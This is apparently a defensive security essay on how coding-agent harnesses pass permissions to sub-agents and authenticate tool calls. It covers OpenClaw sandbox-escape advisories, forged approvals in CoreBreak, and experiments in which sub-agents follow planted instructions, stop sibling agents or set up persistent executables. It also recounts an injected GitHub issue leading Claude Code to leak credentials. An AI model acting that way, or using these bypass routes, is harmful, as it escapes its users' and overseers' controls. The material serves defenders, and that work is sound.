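In OpenCode, plan mode blocks the main agent's tools for editing and writing files. A test in a copy of the opencode repository reproduces issue 26514, in which a sub-agent that the planning agent starts can still modify files. Issue 6527 concerns the same problem. The code combined a filtered version of the parent's permissions with the sub-agent's own, and the result lacked the ban on editing. The test expects the sub-agent to inherit the ban, but it doesn't show whether an official release contains a fix. Until a team has seen its own version of OpenCode pass the test, it should deny editing to every sub-agent that plan mode can start.

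A more serious flaw in OpenClaw let a sandboxed agent start a child under a different agent's configuration, which could have the sandbox turned off. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127* (2026) reports the flaw in versions up to 2026.2.26. From version 2026.3.1 on, OpenClaw blocks sandboxed agents from starting children outside a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) links that CVE number to the advisory GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5.

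Severity ratings for this flaw vary too much for a team to set priorities by one number. Positive Technologies gives 6.9 out of 10, while Intruder lists 7.7 on the same scale and 9.9 on an older one. The 6.9 is based on an attacker doing only limited damage to the integrity of data. The 7.7 is based on serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which seems more realistic for an agent that can run commands on the host machine.

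The fix covered one route, and reports about others followed within two weeks. OpenClaw can also start agents through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which lets one program run another vendor's harness. Barbaste and colleagues found ACP in six of the eleven systems they studied. OpenHands, for example, uses it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. When an agent is started this way, one program has to pass the parent's restrictions to another.

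| Published | What the code failed to carry over | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | The sandbox, when an agent used the ordinary spawn tool to start an ACP session | Refuse such requests from sandboxed sessions |
| 9 March 2026 | The same restriction, when the request came through the `/acp spawn` command | Apply the existing check to the command as well |
| 13 March 2026 | The boundary between siblings, so that a sandboxed sub-agent could steer another child of the same parent | Fixed in version 2026.3.11 |
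| 11 May 2026 | Limits on depth, number of children, control over other sessions and choice of agent, for ACP children of a restricted sub-agent | Store these limits with the child and enforce them, from version 2026.4.22 |

The March entries come from GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3*, *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* and *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (all 2026). The May entry is CVE-2026-44997. Corgea's *OpenClaw's ACP child sessions inherit subagent security envelope constraints* reproduces its advisory, whose title confusingly describes the behaviour after the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) gives it a severity of only 2.3. That seems fair for a missing limit on the number of children, but the missing limit on which agents a sub-agent could start matters more, because a sub-agent that was supposed to start only a read-only helper could have started something more powerful.

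In the case of 9 March, OpenClaw already had the right check. The slash command created the session directly, without calling it. A harness should therefore have a single routine that creates every child, whether the request comes from the model, a user's command, a script or another protocol:

1. Identify the parent and load the child's definition. If the definition has changed since somebody approved it, stop and ask.
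2. Intersect the child's list with the parent's current permissions, and add only what an administrator has granted for this pair.
3. Keep the parent's rules about arguments and approvals in force, with the child's rules as an extra filter.
4. Compare the sandboxes. If the child's would be looser in any respect, refuse to start it.
5. Check the limits on depth, number of children and choice of agent.
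6. Store the result with the child, outside its reach, and use it to check every call.

The routine should tell the parent which tools it removed. Otherwise, the sub-agent in the example may spend its time trying to download a page and return nothing, and the parent won't know why. Step 6 also needs a way to update sub-agents that are already running when a user withdraws a permission.

#### When the documentation is wrong

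Claude Code can write a script, called a dynamic workflow, that runs dozens or hundreds of sub-agents. Its documentation used to state that these sub-agents always ran in `acceptEdits` mode "regardless of the user's session mode". PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported that the sub-agents instead inherited the session's mode, which PromptArmor confirmed in version 2.1.168. In a `bypassPermissions` session, a workflow could therefore run shell commands and call MCP tools without the prompts that a reader of the documentation would have expected.

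PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, calls this elevated permission. It is elevated relative to the documentation, but under the session policy it is ordinary copying, because the sub-agents got the mode the user had already chosen for the parent. In a session that prompts for every edit, the documented rule would have been looser, since each sub-agent could have edited files without asking. The harm was to administrators who had permitted workflows because of a limit that didn't exist.

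Anthropic has since removed this limit from its documentation. By October 2026, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* stated that workflow sub-agents use the session's permission rules and get their mode the same way as other sub-agents. An organisation that wants the limit can instead write deny rules or turn off workflows with the managed setting `disableWorkflows`.

### A formal model of inheritance

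Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, try to state in general what a harness must guarantee when one agent starts another. They describe a system of agents as a tree with the main agent at the root. Each agent has a role, a set of capabilities such as starting or stopping other agents, and a memory, meaning the text and stored notes it can draw on. They then define three invariants, conditions that must hold at all times:

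- **Resource access.** If ρ(*b*) is the role of sub-agent *b*, and τ(ρ(*b*)) the set of tools and services that the role needs, then *Access*(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)).
- **Memory isolation.** A child of agent *a* gets all of *a*'s memory, a part that *a* selects, or none, depending on the mode set for that child. It never gets more than that mode allows.
- **Termination scope.** An agent may stop another only if it has the capability to stop agents and is either the other's parent or the main agent.

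The condition on resource access limits a child by its role, regardless of its parent's access. If the example sub-agent's role includes `deploy`, the condition holds even though the parent lacks that tool. On its own, the condition is the own-list rule in formal notation. Cai and colleagues account for the parent later, in the defence they propose.

#### What they tested

The experiments used OpenClaw in a Linux container with mostly default settings, but with command-line access turned on. Four demonstrations each broke one of the conditions or a variant of it.

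In the clearest example, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. They didn't mention the file to the sub-agent, but it read the file out when it received a message containing "popcorn". The sub-agent had inherited an instruction unrelated to its task. If the instruction had come from an attacker, every sub-agent with a full copy of the main agent's memory would have received it too.

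In another demonstration, a sub-agent with an unrelated starting prompt made a file executable, ran it and set it to start at the next login, and OpenClaw never intervened. In a third, a sub-agent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped a sibling that tracked them. In the last, the main agent recorded a file as safe after a sub-agent had changed its contents, because neither agent was told what the other had done.

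The researchers repeated the tests with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI and got the same behaviour from all five. They conclude that the fault lies in the harness. This is persuasive where the harness lacks a check, because changing the model can't add one. But the paper gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often.

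The results also come from one version and one configuration. Cai and colleagues call the version 3.13. If that is release 2026.3.13, it already included the 13 March fix for control over sibling sub-agents, yet one sibling could still stop another. The fix dealt with sandboxed sub-agents at the end of a chain, while the experiment used sub-agents that keep up a conversation with the user. The current documentation describes more restrictions than the paper found, so a team should repeat the tests before relying on the paper or the documentation.

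Cai and colleagues compared Hermes and Agent Zero with OpenClaw mainly on design. Both are open-source harnesses whose sub-agents do one task and then stop, so the experiment with siblings, which needs a sub-agent that holds a conversation, doesn't apply to them. Their sub-agents start from a prompt written for their role instead of a full copy of the parent's memory, so a planted instruction spreads only if the parent passes it along. Neither harness enforces a list of tools for each role, although Hermes asks the user before it runs commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the better result to missing features, not deliberate protection. If either project adds conversational sub-agents, it will need the checks that OpenClaw lacked.

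#### What they only proposed

The main proposal is a registry of permissions. When an agent starts a child, it registers the child's capabilities and tools, and it can't register anything that it doesn't hold itself. This supplies the missing half of the condition on resource access. With φ(*a*) as the registered tools of agent *a*, every child *b* must satisfy

φ(*b*) ⊆ φ(*a*)

Before each tool call or attempt to start or stop an agent, the harness checks the registry and refuses anything not listed there. For the sub-agent in the example, it would reject `web_fetch` and `deploy`.

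The paper describes how the registry would have kept the one sub-agent from running the executable file and the other from stopping its sibling, but it reports no implementation and no measurements. Several details would need work before anyone could build it:

- The design sets a child's tools to exactly what its role needs. If the role needs `deploy` and the parent lacks it, the two requirements conflict, and the paper doesn't specify whether the registry should trim the list or refuse to start the child.
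- Entries can't change after registration. This stops a misled agent from widening them, but it would also stop a user from withdrawing `run_tests` from a running child.
- An agent can register the right to stop only its direct children. The main agent could then not stop a grandchild, although the condition on termination allows it.
- In the Bitcoin experiment, Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the sub-agent's reasoning, not to a separate tool call, and would have the registry intercept it anyway. But a model's reasoning can't end a process by itself. The harness has to perform some operation, and the check has to cover that operation. If a sub-agent can end its sibling's process with a shell command, only the operating system can reliably prevent it.

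For memory, Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's context into labelled segments and giving the child only those its role is cleared to see. The joke-teller would then never have received the "popcorn" instruction. This works only if the labels are correct, and the paper leaves labelling to future work. A harness can get much of the benefit today by starting each sub-agent with a short prompt written for its task, as Hermes and Agent Zero do. To address errors like the main agent wrongly recording a file as safe, Cai and colleagues also propose a shared log of changes, which an agent would check before acting on something it read earlier.

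### Delegated text can gain authority

Even a perfect intersection controls only which tools each agent can call, not what the agents write to each other. Suppose the sub-agent in the code-review session has only `read_file` and `run_tests`. It reads a test file in which a stranger has written that the build settings are out of date and need a certain change. The sub-agent includes this advice in its report. The parent trusts it as the sub-agent's own finding and makes the change with `edit_file`, which it was always allowed to use. The stranger, who could not call `edit_file`, has caused the edit without any agent gaining permissions.

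The same thing can happen in the other direction, when a parent reads a malicious web page and passes an instruction from it to a child, which receives it as its assignment. In both cases, the recipient can't tell where the text originally came from and treats it as having the authority of the agent that passed it on.

Claude Code guards against one form of this. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action partly by whether the user asked for it. When a workflow script gives a sub-agent its instructions, Claude Code marks them as text that the script produced, so they don't count as a request from the user. Similarly, since version 2.1.210, the keyword that starts a workflow works only in a prompt that the user types. Before that, it worked even inside a comment on a code change that another service had relayed into the conversation.

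When a sub-agent finishes and wakes its parent with the results, OpenClaw runs the parent's new turn under the policy it recorded when the sub-agent started, along with any restrictions that apply now. The returned message can't give the parent extra tools, but it can still influence how the parent uses the tools it has.

#### SEAgent

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose a more general defence called SEAgent. They begin with a broader definition of privilege escalation than one based on the session policy. For a user's request *q*, let *T<sub>q</sub>* be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, including messages between agents. Any action *t* with

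*t* ∉ *T<sub>q</sub>*

counts as an escalation, even if the agent had permission for it. The unwanted edit to the build settings would qualify. As Ji and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows *T<sub>q</sub>* in advance, so a program can't simply compare each action with it.

SEAgent approximates the comparison by tracking where information comes from:

1. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes, for example whether outsiders can write to it or whether it can change something important.
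2. While the agents work, SEAgent records which outputs reached which agent and builds a graph of these flows. The graph continues across messages between agents and across several rounds of conversation.
3. Before a tool call runs, fixed rules examine the path that led to it. They allow the call, block it or put it to the user.

For the code-review session, a rule could require approval for `edit_file` whenever the path includes text that outsiders can write. The stranger's sentence would keep its label in the sub-agent's report, so the parent's edit would trigger a request for approval. Ordinary code applies the rule, so the sentence's wording can't get the edit past the check, as it might if a second language model made the decision.

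Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent in their tests, which drew on the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo and covered instructions planted in tool results and databases, untrusted agents, and confused deputies. On ordinary tasks, SEAgent matched an unprotected agent's success rate. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates each tool, lost up to 34% in task success and wrongly flagged up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised the rate of achieved goals by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens, with about the same delay.

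The success rate of zero applies only to the attacks in those benchmarks, and to labels that the researchers had set correctly. Tracking can also lead to too many approval requests, because someone else has handled almost everything in a shared project. If every such file counts as untrusted, nearly every edit will need approval. SEAgent limits this by selecting which parts of earlier rounds are relevant to the current one, and Ji and colleagues report few false alarms in most scenarios. A team whose agents read public issues all day will probably get more false alarms.

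The design also assumes that tools come from a trusted source, so it does not cover a server that changes a tool after approval. A tool that arrives mid-session has no label. The cautious choice is to treat it as both a source of untrusted text and a sensitive destination until somebody has classified it. The admission prompt for `create_webhook` would be a convenient place to ask for that classification.

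## Authenticating local processes and tool calls

An inheritance rule can keep `deploy` from a sub-agent only if the program that runs `deploy` can identify the source of a request. Suppose the code-review agent works inside a sandbox, and a service outside it, the tool runner, carries out calls that need files or credentials the sandbox can't reach. A helper program inside the sandbox passes the model's requests to the tool runner, and the project's tests run in the same sandbox. The tool runner can run `deploy` because it also serves other sessions, but this session isn't allowed to use `deploy`.

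When a request arrives, the tool runner has to settle three questions:

1. Which process sent the request? It may be the helper, or a test program that found the same connection.
2. May that caller use this tool? The session has `run_tests` but not `deploy`.
3. Did anyone authorise this particular call? The session may use `git_commit`, but only for commits the user has approved.

A correctly identified caller can still send an unauthorised request, because a genuine helper can pass on a request that the model never made. Developers often identify the caller and wrongly assume that everything it sends is authorised.

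### What each channel proves

Local programs can exchange messages in several ways, and each gives the receiver different information about the sender:

| Channel | What the receiver learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe that the harness created | The sender got the pipe from the harness, or from a process that had it | Which of those processes sent the message |
| A Unix socket with peer credentials | The user account, group and process number of the program that connected | Which code that program is running |
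| A port on localhost | The request came from the same machine | Which user or program sent it |
| A bearer secret | The sender has a copy of the secret | How the sender got it |

A pipe is a good choice for a local MCP server because it has no public address, so an unrelated program normally can't connect to it. But if a process leaves the pipe open when it starts another program, that program can use it too.

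With a Unix socket, the operating system supplies the caller's details, including its user account and process number, and an ordinary program can't falsify them. The tool runner can therefore reliably refuse connections from other user accounts. The process number is weaker evidence of which program is calling, because the system can reuse the number after the process ends, and a program can hand an open connection to another program.

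A localhost port is open to every user and program on the machine unless something blocks them. A web page in the user's browser may also be able to reach the port by opening a WebSocket, a persistent two-way connection. The browser identifies the page's site in the `Origin` header, so the server can refuse connections from unknown sites. Local programs can get around this check because they can put anything in that header.

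Anyone with a copy of a bearer secret can use it. Child processes usually inherit environment variables, and other programs can often read a process's command line, so neither is a good place for a secret. A file is better, as long as the sandbox can't read it.

These channels do little to separate two programs in the same sandbox, because such programs usually share a user account, a file system and a network. A malicious test dependency can then read the helper's token file and connect to its socket. It may also be able to start the real helper and send it a request, making the helper a confused deputy.

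Running the helper under its own user account partly solves this. The tool runner can then accept connections from that account only, and the tests can't read the helper's files. The team still has to prevent the tests from starting the helper or sending requests to it. If that isn't practical, the tool runner needs evidence about the call itself.

### Local servers without authentication

Codex has a server mode that lets other programs control the agent, with WebSocket as one connection option. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex App Server* calls this option experimental and unsupported. It describes a listener on localhost as appropriate for local use. At the time, listeners that other machines could reach accepted connections without authentication by default, and OpenAI told users to configure authentication before exposing one.

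OpenAI offers two kinds of token. A capability token is a plain bearer secret, and the server can store just its SHA-256 hash. A signed token can also name its issuer and its audience (the service it is intended for). Codex checks either kind during connection setup, before it accepts any commands. A valid token doesn't establish that anyone authorised the commands that follow, so Codex still needs its ordinary permission checks. On a shared machine, or one that runs untrusted code, a team should turn on tokens for localhost too.

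Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, had a more serious vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) describes code injection combined with missing authentication, which let an unauthenticated remote attacker run code on the server that hosted ADK. Google told users to redeploy production systems and to upgrade local copies of ADK's web interface. The entry lists version 1.28.1 as both affected and fixed, so installing a later version is safer.

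### The CoreBreak findings

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. According to The Hacker News (2026), the affected programs ran any data that had the structure of a tool call, without checking that a model had produced it. In several cases the model never ran, so its system prompt and content filters had no effect.

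The flaws share a missing check, but the attacker needed a different starting position for each:

| Product | Flaw | Severity (of 10) | What an attacker needed first | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | Permission to call the agent | On AWS's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
| Google's ADK for Python, tool confirmations | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | A way to add events to a session's history | Version 2.5.0 |
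| Google's ADK for Python, resumable mode | No separate number | None | Resumable mode, and a way to submit a function call as a user | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel's Codex package | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Code already running in a Linux sandbox | Version 1.0.29 |
| Vercel's OpenCode package | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | Code already running in a Linux sandbox | Version 1.0.28 |

Google based its score on the assumption that the attacker needs no privileges. As trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out, whether that is true depends on how the developer built the application and who can write to its session history. The advisories don't mention whether anyone used these flaws before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that they gave demonstration code to the vendors but did not publish it.

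#### Vercel trusted a command line

Vercel's AI SDK is a library for building AI applications. Two of its packages run Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox and let them use tools on the host machine. A relay receives tool requests from inside the sandbox, much like the tool runner in the example.

The relay had to distinguish its approved helper from other programs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, it accepted any process whose command line contained the path of an allowed helper script. The relay read the command line from Linux's process records. But whoever starts a program can choose its command line, and the program can overwrite it while running, so it doesn't prove which code is running.

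The attack worked only if a session with at least one host tool was active and the sandbox contained untrusted code, such as a malicious dependency or build script. That code could then look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services if the host offered tools for these. Many coding agents run other people's build scripts every day, so these conditions are more common than one would expect from the score of 6.3.

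Vercel removed the command-line check instead of making it stricter. The relay now requires a short-lived, one-time authorisation that matches the tool name and input Vercel's software observed in a model event. Because the relay checks that the call was authorised, it no longer has to recognise the helper. If a malicious script sends the request before the helper does, the tool still performs only the call the model requested, but the script may receive the result.

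The new check depends on the component that observes the model's events. NVD describes the OpenCode package's bridge as sandboxed, so a team should confirm that untrusted code in the sandbox can't alter it. If a team can't upgrade, the advisories suggest using these packages only with trusted repositories and dependencies, or offering only harmless host tools. The CVE entry for the Codex package mistakenly names the OpenCode package, so the two are easy to confuse when checking versions.

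#### Google trusted a returned approval

Google added a confirmation step to ADK in version 1.14.0, according to NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v1.14.0* (2025). A developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, ADK pauses and sends a confirmation request with an identifier. The approver's answer comes back in the session as an event with a matching identifier, and ADK runs the tool.

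NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) lists three checks that ADK did not make on the answer:

- that the tool belonged to the agent that was running
- that the tool needed confirmation at all
- that the arguments matched the original call in the session's history

An attacker who could add events to the history could therefore forge an approval for a call the model had never made. Even when the call was real, ADK could have run it with different arguments from those approved. As trackr.live notes, an approval log entry from an older version therefore doesn't establish that ADK ran the same call the approver saw.

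Version 2.5.0 makes all three checks. Since the comparison uses the session's history, developers still have to keep untrusted people from writing to it.

The same release fixed a separate flaw in resumable mode, an optional feature that lets an agent continue a paused run. ADK accepted function calls in user messages and could run them without the model, but it now rejects them. The Hacker News warns that the published CVE covers only the forged confirmations, so a team that tracks fixes by CVE number should record this one separately.

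#### AWS trusted the last message

Developers use the `InvokeHarness` request to message an agent in AWS's AgentCore service. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the latest message contained a tool-use block, the structure a model normally uses to request a tool, the harness could run the named tool directly. The sender had to be an authenticated user, but permission to message the agent doesn't include permission to choose its tool calls. For example, a sender could use the agent's shell in ways the agent was supposed to refuse, because the call didn't go through the model.

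The damage was limited to the tools the developer had configured. AWS's servers now reject any tool-use block that a caller puts in the final message, whichever tool it names, and customers don't need to do anything.

Some applications have a legitimate reason to carry out a call themselves and send back the result, and the harness supports this. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the harness stores the model's request in the session, and the application returns only a result that matches the pending request. The caller never has to send the request back, so it can't replace it with a different one.

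#### The dispute over Strands

Strands is an open-source library for building agents, and Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness is built on it. The Python version of Strands has a similar shortcut. If the latest message contains a tool-use block, it skips the model and runs the tool. The Hacker News checked the code on 5 August 2026 and found the shortcut still there.

AWS does not treat this as a flaw in Strands. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* states that an agent treats its message history as trusted input, and that developers should build the history from their own application, not from input a caller can shape. If an application must accept history from callers, the developer should remove tool-use blocks from the end of it. This may take more than one pass, because deleting a message that contains only a tool-use block can leave another such message at the end. Even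 then, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can mislead the model about what a tool returned, though it can't start a tool directly.

Ingber and Ivgi object that AWS changed only the documentation, not the code. AWS told them that customers are responsible for the behaviour under its shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. In April, somebody had proposed removing the shortcut from Strands, warning that outsiders could inject tool calls through it. The project closed the proposal in June without adopting it.

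AWS has a reasonable case, because a library can't know whether a message came from a trusted database or a stranger's web request, and trackr.live considers the shortcut a legitimate way to resume work when the history contains only the framework's own messages. However, Strands already has a narrower mechanism that restores a tool call the agent itself stored before an interruption. This covers at least one reason to resume without the model and doesn't rely on whatever message is last. Strands could require developers to turn on the broader shortcut. Developers who had never read the security page would then be safe, though applications that depend on the shortcut would need a small change.

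The present arrangement is also hard to audit. Wysopal notes in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that dependency scanners look for known flaws in particular versions, and there is no patched version for this behaviour. A scanner can report that a program uses Strands, but not whether strangers can write to its message history, so teams have to trace that themselves.

The protection in AgentCore's managed harness doesn't cover agents that developers run on AgentCore Runtime, the service underneath it. AWS tells those developers to check that the incoming prompt is plain text and to reject or remove tool-use blocks before passing anything to the agent. Rejecting the whole request is simpler unless the application needs structured messages.

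### Signed approvals

Web applications often send an approval through the browser, which the server doesn't control. In a typical chat application built with Vercel's AI SDK, the server doesn't store the conversation. The browser sends the whole history with each request, including any approvals, so a user can edit any of it.

NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202* describes a flaw that followed from this. A client could send a forged history in which the model had requested a tool and the user had approved it, and the server would run the tool with whatever arguments the client chose. The flaw was separate from CoreBreak, and Vercel credits Claude and Anthropic's security team with finding it. The server now checks the arguments against the tool's schema and rechecks whether the tool needs approval.

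Those checks don't prove that an approval is genuine. For that, the AI SDK can sign each approval request with an HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the secret key can compute. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* states that the signature covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and its arguments. If any of them changes, the server rejects the approval before the tool runs. A server-side denial stops the call even when the signature is valid.

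Signing is off by default. Without it, a client can still bypass the approver by forging an approval with acceptable arguments. Anyone who uses these approvals for payments, deletions or other sensitive actions should turn signing on. The approver must also be entitled to approve the call, since signing doesn't prevent users from approving their own requests.

Even a signed approval can fail if the program combines the fields carelessly. The AI SDK originally joined them with line breaks before computing the HMAC. Writing ↵ for a line break, consider two pairs of fields:

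- tool name `a↵b` and call identifier `c`
- tool name `a` and call identifier `b↵c`

Both become `a↵b↵c`, so a signature for one is valid for the other. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36* describes the fix, which writes the fields as JSON so that a line break inside a field can't look like a separator. The encoding must be injective, which means that

*encode*(*x*) = *encode*(*y*) only if *x* = *y*

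Few real tool names contain line breaks, so the practical risk was probably small. Still, anyone who writes their own signing code can easily make the same mistake.

According to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*, changing the secret key makes approvals that the server signed with the old key fail unless both keys remain valid for a while. If an approval failed, the user would have to approve the same action again.

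A signature doesn't by itself prevent replay, the repeated use of one valid approval. TanStack warns that the basic approval flow in its AI library, which also rebuilds approvals from the client's history, does not guarantee that replay is blocked or that a call runs exactly once. Replay hardly matters for `read_file`, but reusing the approval for a payment could send the money twice. To prevent replay, the server needs a record of the approvals it has already used.

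### A one-time authorisation for `run_tests`

The tool runner in the code-review session can combine these protections. Suppose that at minute 15 the model asks to run the tests in `tests/unit`. The harness creates an authorisation with six fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `review-417` | Use in a different session |
| Agent | `main` | Use by a sub-agent |
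| Tool | `run_tests` | Use for `deploy` |
| Hash of arguments | SHA-256 of `{"folder":"tests/unit"}` | A change of folder |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after issue | Use long after the decision |
| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | A second use |

A nonce is a value that the harness uses only once. The harness puts the arguments into a fixed form before hashing them, as it does for tool definitions. With *K* as a secret key, the signature is

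σ = HMAC(*K*, *encode*(*session*, *agent*, *tool*, *argument hash*, *expiry*, *nonce*))

The harness issues the authorisation in this order:

1. It receives the model's response over its own connection to the model provider, not from a message in the conversation history.
2. It checks the request against the current session policy and asks the user if a rule requires approval.
3. It fills in the fields, computes σ and sends both to the helper with the request. The 30 seconds begin only now, so the authorisation can't expire while the user is deciding.

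The helper passes everything to the tool runner, which then does the following:

1. It recomputes the signature from the fields and refuses the call if the result differs from σ.
2. It compares the session and agent with those assigned to this connection when the harness set it up. It doesn't take them from the request, because the sender could write anything there.
3. It compares the tool and the hash of the actual arguments with the authorisation.
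4. It checks the expiry time, and whether the current policy still allows the call.
5. It records the nonce as used and refuses the call if the nonce was already on record. Looking up the nonce and recording it must be a single operation, or two simultaneous copies could both pass.
6. It runs the tests.

Most attempts to misuse the authorisation fail at a predictable step:

| What arrives | Result |
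|---|---|
| The original request | The tests run |
| The same request again | Refused, because the nonce is on record |
| The folder changed to `tests/integration` | Refused, because the argument hash differs |
| The folder and the hash both changed | Refused, because the signature no longer matches |
| A request for `deploy` with this authorisation | Refused, because the tool differs |
| The original request, first sent after a minute | Refused, because it has expired |
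| Two copies at the same moment | One runs |

The tool runner records the nonce before it runs the tool. If the machine crashes in between, the tests don't run and the harness has to issue a new authorisation. If the runner recorded the nonce afterwards, a crash could lead to the tool running twice, which would be much worse for `deploy` than for a test run. The runner needs to keep each nonce only until the authorisation expires. At ten calls a second and a lifetime of 30 seconds, that is about 300 entries. They must survive a restart, and if several machines run tools, they must all share the same list.

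The key *K* has to stay outside the sandbox, since any program that can read it can create authorisations. With an HMAC, the tool runner could also create them, because the same key both signs and verifies. This is acceptable if the same team operates the harness and the tool runner. If a different team or company operates the tool runner, the harness should use a public-key signature, so that the tool runner can verify authorisations but not create them.

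Some systems don't need a signature. If the harness runs the tool itself, it can keep a list of pending calls in memory, check each request against the list and delete each entry after use. This is simpler than signing, and there is no key to protect. AWS's stored requests follow this general approach. A signature becomes useful when the authorisation has to pass through a browser, a queue or a sandbox, or when the program that checks it can't access the harness's memory.

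If the helper receives a refusal, it should report the reason to the harness so that someone can investigate. It shouldn't automatically request a new authorisation, because if a malicious program has already used the nonce, repeated retries could run the same action several times.

### What a valid authorisation doesn't prove

A valid authorisation proves only that the harness approved one exact call. The model may still have been unwise to request it. Wysopal describes an internal test at Roblox in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. The model requested these actions itself and nobody forged a tool call, so a one-time authorisation would have been valid if the session policy allowed them. Narrow rules for each call, a sandbox and limits on where data can go are still necessary.

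The hash covers the arguments but not the files they refer to. The agent could edit `tests/unit` after the harness issued the authorisation, and the same request would then run different code. A 30-second lifetime leaves less time for such an edit but doesn't prevent it. If the content matters, as it would for a release, the authorisation should include the hash of the code version, and `deploy` should release only that version.

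A genuine model response is also only as trustworthy as the model service that produced it. AWS warns that callers who can set certain fields of an `InvokeHarness` request can send the agent's model requests to a different provider or address. Such a caller could direct the requests to their own server and have it return a tool call. The harness would receive a real response from its configured model address, so a one-time authorisation based on that response would pass every check above. AWS advises removing the model settings from untrusted callers' requests or accepting only values from an approved list.

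## Authenticating remote tool servers and passing on credentials

A one-time authorisation works when the harness and the tool runner belong to the same team or have exchanged keys. A remote MCP server usually belongs to another company, which has its own user accounts and no reason to accept the harness's signature. Suppose the user connects the agent to a customer's issue tracker at minute 12 of the code-review session, because the customer first reported the bug there. The tracker has to establish which user the agent works for and what that user allows it to do, and the harness has to make sure that the user's credentials reach only the tracker.

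MCP uses OAuth to authorise access to remote tool servers. The harness is the OAuth client, and the MCP server holds the protected data. An authorisation server signs the user in and issues access tokens, which the harness presents to the MCP server.

### Connecting at minute 12

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document. It can also list the scopes the request needs, which are named permissions such as `issues:read`.
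2. The harness fetches the document, which names the authorisation server, and then fetches that server's own metadata.
3. The harness obtains a client ID, which identifies it to the authorisation server.
4. The harness makes up a secret for this attempt and opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains a hash of the secret, the scopes and the address of the MCP server.
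5. The user signs in and approves the request. The browser brings a code back to the harness.
6. The harness exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. An intercepted code is useless without the secret. OAuth calls this protection PKCE.
7. The harness sends the token with every request to the MCP server, which validates it each time.

The server returns status 401 for an invalid or expired token and status 403 for a token that lacks a required scope. After a 403, the harness can ask for a new token that adds the missing scopes to those it requested before, so a session's token tends to gain permissions over time.

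The harness may also start with too many scopes. If the server lists no scopes in step 1, the harness should request every scope in the server's metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this rule because a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorisation server and the user should decide. But it also warns that users abandon consent pages with too many scopes, and that a thief can do more with a broad token. A team can avoid the problem by capping each server's scopes in the harness's configuration. In the example, the user grants `issues:read` and `issues:write`, because the agent will comment on the bug later.

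The user's consent in step 5 permits the harness to change issues in the tracker, but the session policy still determines which of the tracker's tools the model may call. An unattended session has nobody to complete step 5, so an administrator has to set up its credentials beforehand.

In step 2, the harness fetches addresses that the MCP server supplies, so a malicious server could direct it to a machine inside the user's company network. For harnesses that run on a server, Model Context Protocol recommends requiring HTTPS, blocking private network addresses and applying the same checks to redirects.

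### Tokens for one server only

The address in step 4 ties the token to the tracker. The tracker's MCP server must reject a token that the authorisation server issued for another service, such as the user's calendar. Without that check, anyone who obtained a calendar token could use it to read issues.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the protection depends on the authorisation server supporting this use of the address. Clients must send the address regardless, but an authorisation server that ignores it may issue a token that names no particular recipient. The MCP server then has to find another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

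The MCP server also must not pass on the token it receives from the harness. For example, the tracker's MCP server might store attachments with a separate file service. If it forwards that token and the file service accepts it, the file service may treat the request as already checked. The file service's logs may also attribute the request to the wrong party, and the harness could bypass the MCP server's limits by calling the file service directly. The MCP server should act as an OAuth client and get its own token for the file service.

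Some organisations put a gateway in front of all their MCP servers and check permissions there. The 2026 revision makes this easier because each web request has the method and the tool's name in its headers. A gateway that reads only the headers still relies on the server to refuse a request whose body names a different tool. The protocol defines an error for this mismatch.

Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu, argues that a gateway isn't enough because it implies trusting all traffic behind it. In a talk described in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he said that each service needs its own policy engine, though he acknowledged that this produces more logs than people can easily use. His company benefits from this argument, but the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked,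 supports it wherever a request can reach a service without passing through the gateway.

### Session identifiers don't prove identity

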